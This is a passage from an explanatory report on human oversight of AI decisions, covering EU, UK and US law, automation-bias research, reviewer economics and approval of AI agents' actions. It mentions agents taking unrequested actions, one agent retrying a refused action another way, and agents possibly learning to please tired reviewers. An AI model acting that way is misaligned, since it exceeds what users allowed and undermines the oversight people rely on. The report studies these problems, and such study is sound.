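The separate judgement that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for in September 2026 is a stricter test. It would be hard to pass in the clocking-in example, because the manager sees the flag before consulting the data behind it. But as Crick points out, the committee's proposals, which include an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory regulator, are only recommendations. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline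 to respond has passed without any commitments.

### An official's duty to ask about the system

Public officials may already have a duty to check a machine's advice, under rules that predate AI. English courts have long held that when Parliament gives a decision to an official, the official must actually make it, and may not hand it to somebody else or follow a fixed policy blindly. In a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, the House of Lords added that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that these rules on discretionary power can apply to officials who use algorithms. On this view, an official who accepts a risk score without finding out what it measures or how often it is wrong has not made enough inquiries, and a court could quash the decision.

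The closest precedent is a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling against South Wales Police, whose facial recognition cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The police pointed out that an officer always confirmed a match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software for bias, and remarked that humans also make mistakes, particularly when identifying people.

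This is a stronger position than Article 22's, because adding a human doesn't remove the duty. If anything, the human has to make the inquiries. But the court based its ruling on a statutory duty to consider equality, which is more specific than the general duty to make inquiries. Under the general duty, judges usually intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. Neither duty helps someone rejected by a private employer.

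### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build *high-risk* systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no test for whether a human made a particular decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign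 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Adding a human generally doesn't exempt a system from these rules. Tools that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. The Act would therefore still cover software that scores job applicants on their personal qualities, however carefully a recruiter reviewed the scores.

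Article 14's weakness is that it deals with what the overseer can do, whether or not they do it. If a well-trained recruiter approves every recommendation unread, the builder has still met its design duty, and the employer may have met its duty to appoint somebody suitable. The Act's main response is its requirement to support awareness of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

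These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Some press reports still give the original date.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in making organisations prove that a human decided. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Under rules the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, the state presumes that a system had this influence if it produced a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became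 a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text and notes that it is not yet final.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had reasonably enough time to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review.

An employer can also point to a decision that departed from the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager simply hired the first name on the list.

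If the presumption stands, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what part the system played. A candidate who asks for a human review should get one within 45 days, and AI may not assist in it. An employer avoids these duties if it can prove that a person really made the decision. As in Europe, human involvement can exempt an employer from the rules, but a signature alone is no longer enough to show it.

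Colorado considered an even more demanding kind of evidence. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards. Under the stricter one, an employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. That would help distinguish a manager who agrees with the machine from one who defers to it, because seeing the score first may influence how a manager reads the whole application. The more lenient standard depended on whether the manager had reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and knowledge to decide. Most of the evidence Staney quotes from the adopted text comes from the lenient version, but the adopted text adds sufficient time.

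Treating disagreement as evidence of independent judgment could also lead an employer to tell its managers to depart from the ranking now and then, whether or not the ranking was wrong. This would raise its override rate without anyone having thought harder about a candidate.

Employers might also get around the rules by replacing scores with AI-written summaries of each application, because the Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. These summaries might steer a recruiter just as strongly by what they leave out. The August draft partly addressed this by counting any opinion or characterisation as an output that can trigger the presumption. A summary that called someone a poor communicator should then be covered, but one that omitted their best job might not be.

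Business groups wanted a narrower presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft went beyond the statute and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise would not bind anyone later.

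The state can't enforce the Act for now. The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in court, and the federal government joined the case on its side. A *Minute Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, issued in April with both sides' agreement, also covers the Act, which replaces that law. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Employers therefore seem to face no penalty under the Act for what they do in its first weeks, and perhaps for much longer.

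California's privacy agency has chosen a trigger closer to Article 22's. Its rules on automated decisions, which exist alongside SB 947, also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This is a reasonable definition of human review, but the rules do not presume that the review was inadequate.

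### A recruiter with a ranked list

The table compares the four main regimes.

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A–22D | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| Trigger | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A high-risk use, whether or not a human decides | An output that materially influences an important decision |
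| Evidence of real review | What the reviewers did in the case and what qualified them | Active review of each person's case by someone able to change the result | A design that allows oversight, and a suitable overseer | Independent review of other information, with enough time, authority and expertise |
| Who must prove it | The organisation, once somebody challenges it | The organisation, which should keep records | The system's builder for the design, and its user for the overseer | The employer, against a presumption |
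| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for most firms | $20,000 per violation, after 60 days to put it right |

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and software ranks them by how well they seem to fit. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications in full, invites eight people to interview and turns down the other 12. The recruiter then rejects the remaining 380 with one click.

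Under the GDPR, those 380 people have a good case that the decision was solely automated. The employer would then need to rely on one of the three exceptions. European guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but that would be hard to argue for 400. The 12 people whose applications the recruiter read and rejected probably fall outside Article 22. They could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking, but the Court of Justice has not applied that reasoning to hiring.

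The 380 resemble the red candidates in the ICO's case study. In Britain, the employer may reject them automatically but must offer them the safeguards, including a human if they ask for one. It owes the other 12 no such safeguards if the recruiter actually weighed their applications. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful when a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers before deciding, and also has access to their CVs.

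Once the AI Act's duties apply, the software will count as high-risk for all 400 applications. Its builder will have to make the ranking understandable and easy to disregard, and the employer will have to have a trained person with real authority oversee it. Article 14 itself would not require that person to open the 380 applications, but the builder's instructions, which the employer must follow, could.

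In Colorado, the state would presume that the ranking influenced every decision, because the recruiter saw it. The employer could probably rebut this for the 12 if it had kept a record of the recruiter reading their applications. It would have no such evidence for the 380 and would owe each of them an explanation. If a tenth of them asked for a human review, the employer could have to carry out 38 reviews without AI. It might then seem cheaper to read more applications in the first place. California's privacy rules would give the 380 less. They would receive notice and could ask how the system worked, but an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if its tool only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

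Much depends on whether the applicant ranked 21st learns that no one read their application. In Britain and the EU, an employer that believes its recruiter made the decision has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, and the ICO found that employers were often wrong to believe this. Under Colorado's presumption, an employer without records has to assume it owes the applicant an explanation.

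## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Colorado's rules and the ICO's guidance describe a reviewer with the knowledge and authority to disagree with a machine, on the assumption that such a person will improve the machine's decisions. Psychologists and engineers have spent more than forty years studying people who supervise machines, and their findings only partly support that assumption.

### Why careful people miss a machine's mistakes

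Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a *commission error*, the person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured commission errors among 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experimenters had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to about 45.

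*Complacency* is the related tendency to check a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. This is usually a sensible way to save effort, but it means few people are paying attention when the machine fails. Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked participants to search cluttered images for a target, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who reviews a very accurate AI is likewise looking for errors that seldom appear.

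In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, and so is less prepared to take over when needed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have found an example of this in four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22 per cent of patients when working without the AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

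In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared evidence of this kind with 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches. People wrongly follow algorithms and wrongly overrule them, even when they are free to decide. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green also warned that promising human review gives governments a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm.

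The seven documents did not define "meaningful", but regulators have since begun to define it. A better definition doesn't make reviewers better at spotting errors. But Green also cites a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

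### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

Clerks in Polish job centres had less room to disagree with an algorithm. From 2014 they used one that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a person could apply for. Some of its data came from an interview with fixed answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, the question about what kept a person out of work had 22 possible answers. The algorithm put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

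The clerks could change the profile, but accepted it in 99.4 per cent of cases. This limits how many of the algorithm's mistakes they can have corrected, though it doesn't prove that they were failing. If the algorithm misplaced 5 per cent of people, the clerks would have corrected only about one mistake in eight, even if every change they made was right.

HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, so some clerks may have noticed mistakes and let them stand. If this, rather than automation bias, was the main reason mistakes went uncorrected, training clerks to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless the job centres also gave them more authority.

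### People and AI compared with either alone

Single cases can mislead, but two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a broader picture. The first, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

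People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23. That loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, when the task was to choose between fixed options, as it is in most decisions about loans, jobs or benefits. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human then made the final decision, which is what many human-in-the-loop mandates require.

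When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two beat either alone, by 0.46. Adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who had to identify birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

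Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers built a system in which AI agents find, read and analyse new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the pattern is the same in an almost entirely different set of studies.

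Both analyses weaken the claim that a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate. They measure only task performance, so they can't show whether a human makes a decision fairer or more acceptable to the person it affects.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A short calculation shows why a reviewer can make a good machine worse. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers and a person reviews each one. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

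errors after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after human review are those the reviewer misses plus those the reviewer adds. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 of them but introduces 27 errors among the 900 correct ones. That leaves 77 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If a better AI gets only 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects 5 but introduces about 30 errors, which raises the error rate from 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

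Review reduces errors only if *eh* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means the AI's error rate, *e*, must be above *f* / (*h* + *f*). For this reviewer the threshold is about 5.7 per cent. As AI improves, its error rate falls below the threshold in more tasks, and the accuracy case for review gets weaker.

Wilson and colleagues go further and infer from the first meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The formula doesn't support this if the reviewer's habits stay the same, since an error rate of 3.5 per cent is still lower than 7.7. A better AI still improves reviewed decisions, but by less than it would if nobody reviewed them. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 3 per cent of correct answers would make 3 per cent of decisions wrong even if the AI were perfect.

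Under the formula, a reviewer who approves everything has an *h* and an *f* of zero, and so leaves the error rate unchanged. Judged on accuracy alone, such a reviewer does less harm when checking a very good AI than a conscientious reviewer who is often mistaken.

But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and they rarely are. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment annoys a customer, who can try again, but one that lets through a fraudulent transfer may never recover the money. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, reviewing the AI that errs in 1 per cent of cases is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful override. For an AI that errs in one case per thousand, the ratio has to exceed about 60. If errors are so rare that the reviewer also becomes less alert and catches only a fifth of them, it has to exceed about 150.

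Human review is easily justified for some decisions, such as launching a weapon, deleting a hospital's records or shutting down part of a power grid. It makes most sense there when the reviewer can only stop or delay the action, because a mistaken delay usually does little harm. It makes least sense for large numbers of moderately important decisions where wrongly blocking an action does about as much harm as wrongly allowing it. Many decisions about jobs, loans and benefits fit that description, and legislators have required a human most often for these.

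### Approving what an agent does

AI agents make review harder because they take many actions instead of giving one answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can properly read them. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and after enough requests for permission they stop paying attention to what they approve (*approval fatigue*). They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a form of Bainbridge's irony.

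Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software, approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

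Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The announcement gives *h* but not *f*, the share of harmless commands wrongly blocked, for either the testers or the automated check. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent on *h*.

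Two smaller experiments measured what reviewers catch and what they miss. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions and about 6 per cent of the necessary ones.

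The other experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), dealt with harm that builds up over several steps. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. In the experiment, 80 volunteers reviewed a series of requests, half of them unsafe. Some saw only a short description of the action on the approval screen. Others saw the user's original instructions, the history of the file, and a sentence stating what the action would do.

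The table applies the threshold from the formula to these results.

| Form of review | Bad actions blocked (h) | Good actions blocked (f) | Share of bad actions above which review reduces errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action (Yan) | 60% | 6% | 9% |
| Short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8% | 16% |
| Instructions, history and consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | 14% | 16% |

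The fuller screen helped people catch many more unsafe requests, but they also refused more harmless ones, in almost the same proportion. If only 1 per cent of an agent's requests were unsafe, an unsafe action would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal before either screen was worth using. Leaking a client's invoices probably does that much harm, but saving a draft in the wrong folder doesn't, and users who are asked to approve both learn to click "yes". People in both experiments also saw far more bad actions than real users are likely to see, and would probably catch a smaller share if such actions were rare.

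Many users turn off AI agents' requests for approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

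High approval rates are a poor measure of how far people trust their agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another way of doing the same thing.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train an agent using user approval as a sign of success, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not show that this has happened.

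### Remedies and what they cost

Reviewers can guard against automation bias by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first: a delay before the AI's advice appeared and a button people had to press to see it. Taken together, these methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice than ordinary explanations did, though they didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Judging first also saves little or no time, because the reviewer still does the whole job. That may be one reason Colorado's final rules don't require it.

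Explaining the AI's reasoning is cheaper and more popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 one found that AI help improved on people's unaided performance by more when the AI's answers came with explanations, though other features of those experiments may account for this. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes research in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had something to check, such as a source or a visible inconsistency.

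The fuller approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested similarly links its summary to the events behind it. Its users took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 for the short description, and reported a much heavier workload. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra information. A plain log with the same facts did nearly as well, and the difference could have been due to chance.

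An organisation can also plant known errors among the real cases to see whether its reviewers notice. Airport security does this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting errors measures a reviewer's catch rate, which approval figures don't show, and may also improve it. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff performance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people work towards it. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct answers.

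Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts, but don't measure how much any of these would help. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would not be enough alone. Even if fatigue caused all of the decline during a session, keeping every session short would have raised the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught to only about 17 per cent. Limits on caseload may help more where reviewers start out skilled and motivated. US rules allow laboratory staff to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides a day, and require the laboratory to recheck a tenth of those that seem normal. Employers would need more reviewers if they adopted similar limits, or if they had staff regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills.

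Having people review fewer decisions looks more promising, if they review the right ones. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions and 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. The difference suggests that people pay more attention when a decision covers a whole piece of work, though a plan may simply give them more to disagree with.

Letting users set general rules in advance worked badly. Yan had a third group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to review every action. Overall, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points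 lower, yet they felt just as much in control.

Dividing the work between people and AI is another way to use people's attention better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate, for example, on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that the division was the cause. A mandate that divided the work would reserve certain cases or questions for a human instead of requiring one to look at everything. People whose cases went to the AI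 might object, since many of them wanted a human too.

Green would move the main human judgement to before an algorithm is adopted. A government agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human review it promised would work. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal. An agency that had never measured what its reviewers catch could no longer present them as a safeguard. This process would cost less than careful review of every case, but the approval would apply only to the system the agency had tested. Each time the supplier replaced the model, the AI's error rate would change and the reviewers' habits might change with it, so the agency would have to measure both again.

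## How cost and competition shrink the human's part

Measuring how well reviewers catch errors costs money, and giving them enough time to do it well costs far more. Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and its reviewers earn $40 an hour. If they spend six minutes on each decision, review takes 1,000 hours and costs $40,000 a day. If they spend ten seconds, it takes about 28 hours and costs about $1,100. On eight-hour shifts, the company needs 125 people for the careful review and four for the quick one.

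If a rule requires only that a human be involved, a company can keep the reviewer's post without keeping meaningful review. Cutting the time per case saves this company almost $39,000 a day, while abolishing the last four posts would save only another $1,100. To abolish them, the company would have to break the rule or lobby to change it, and it would lose somebody to blame when a decision goes wrong. Raising each reviewer's daily target from 80 cases to 100 avoids these problems, and few people outside the company would notice.

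The gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of checking it is likely to widen. Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), argue that computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while the cost of checking the results depends on human time. Better AI also makes it harder to keep a reviewer attentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses workers who check an AI's answers and whose pay depends on accuracy. Checking changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake, so the reward needed to keep workers checking grows as mistakes become rarer.

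Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer effort worth $1 per case and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 5 percentage points, so the reviewer needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct result to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the bonus must be at least $200. A company could avoid the rising bonus by rewarding something else, such as catching planted errors. Otherwise, organisations overpay for supervision "or quietly lose it", according to Knowledge at Wharton's account of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

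### From every case to a sample

The company in the example has several ways to cut its costs.

| What people review | Hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, for six minutes | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Every decision, for ten seconds | 28 | $1,100 |
| Every decision, for ten seconds, at $10 an hour | 28 | $280 |
| The 5% that software flags, for six minutes | 50 | $2,000 |
| A random 1%, for six minutes | 10 | $400 |

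Cuts in review time per case are the hardest to document, because companies seldom publish how long reviews take. In software, Fortune (2026) reported that companies were pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. Unless a company adds reviewers at the same rate, they have less time for each change. Reviewers can also take shortcuts. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for letting AI do it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

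One remote assistant can cover dozens of robotaxis. Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants had less than two minutes per ride on average. They advise a car when it needs help but don't approve each manoeuvre. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

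The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that two of Waymo's four assistance centres are in the Philippines. Lower wages are an obvious attraction, though a company that runs cars all night may also want staff in another time zone. Senator Markey's office found that no other major US operator used remote assistants overseas, and argued that distance adds risks to safety, security and privacy. Waymo's assistants must hold driving licences and pass background checks, so lower-paid reviewers aren't necessarily less competent. Some reviewers have become more expensive. McClune describes senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them.

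AI agents have moved furthest towards having people review only exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In August the company made "auto mode", which relies on an automated check, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

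Speed was a large part of the appeal. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more "pull requests", the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt, told InfoQ (2026) that users could now leave the agent unattended. OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode.

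At Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving company, agents work unattended, but engineers review the finished code. Anthropic still advises users to check important changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode may even have made the agent safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

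Utah has approved a plan that would reduce human review of AI prescription renewals to a sample. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled repeat prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. Seven months after launch, the programme was still in its first phase.

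Early results partly support the plan. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, and the figure rose to 97 per cent after a second opinion. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. If the remaining 3 per cent were real mistakes, doctors who reviewed one renewal in ten would catch about 3 mistakes in every 1,000 renewals and miss 27. Sampling can show whether a system is getting worse, but it would not protect the nine in ten patients whose renewals no doctor reviewed.

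### Two lenders, two kinds of review

A company that valued careful review might still pay for it if its competitors did the same. A simple game shows why this is hard to sustain. Two lenders each make 10,000 decisions a day and earn $100,000 a day before they pay for review or for mistakes. Each can review carefully, for $40,000, or quickly, for about $1,000. Suppose also that:

- quick review leads to mistakes that cost the lender $10,000 a day in complaints and refunds;
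- a lender that reviews quickly while its rival is careful can undercut the rival and take $20,000 of its daily profit;
- if both review quickly, competition makes them pass the whole $39,000 saving on to borrowers.

The table gives each lender's daily profit in thousands of dollars, with lender A's first.

| | B reviews carefully | B reviews quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews carefully | 60, 60 | 40, 109 |
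| A reviews quickly | 109, 40 | 50, 50 |

A and B each earn more by reviewing quickly, whatever the other does, so both end up with $50,000 instead of the $60,000 each would have had if both had been careful. Borrowers pay less, but more of them suffer from mistakes.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on what mistakes cost the lender. If they cost more than $20,000 a day, a lender with a quick rival does better to review carefully. Above $59,000, careful review is better whatever the rival does. Between those amounts, each lender does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the market could settle with one careful, expensive lender and one quick, cheap one. Whether the lenders want a rule against quick review also depends on price competition. If both could review quickly and keep the savings, they would each earn $89,000 and have no reason to want one.

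*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle such dilemmas, includes a similar one in which two AI companies each choose between protecting their clients' human workers and automating as fast as possible. Each company does worst if it protects workers while the other automates.

More competitors may make the problem worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers who are also their industry's customers. Each firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but all the firms share the loss when those workers spend less, so in a market of ten a firm bears only a tenth of the loss it causes. The firms automate more than is good for their combined profits, and a voluntary agreement fails because each gains by breaking it. The model concerns jobs rather than human review of decisions, but public trust could work in much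 the same way. If a scandal at one lender makes borrowers suspicious of all lenders, the careless lender bears only part of the loss.

### What a mandate leaves open

A law that requires a human to approve every loan puts the same minimum cost on both lenders, so neither can gain an advantage by dismissing its last reviewers. But that advantage was worth only about $1,000 a day, and the law doesn't change the table, since a human signs in all four outcomes. The lenders still decide how many minutes a reviewer spends on each loan before signing.

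A law that also required adequate time for review, as Colorado's test does for employers that want to rebut its presumption, could change these incentives. Suppose a regulator could fine a lender $500 for each hasty review, which is SB 947's penalty per violation. With 10,000 hasty reviews a day, even a 1 per cent chance of paying each fine would add $50,000 to the expected daily cost of reviewing quickly. That and the $10,000 for mistakes would be just enough to make careful review the better choice whatever the rival did.

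Compliance would be hard to prove. The regulator would need records of how long each review took, and a reviewer can leave a case open for six minutes while doing something else. A rule on review time would also need a test of what reviewers catch, such as planting errors in the cases they review.

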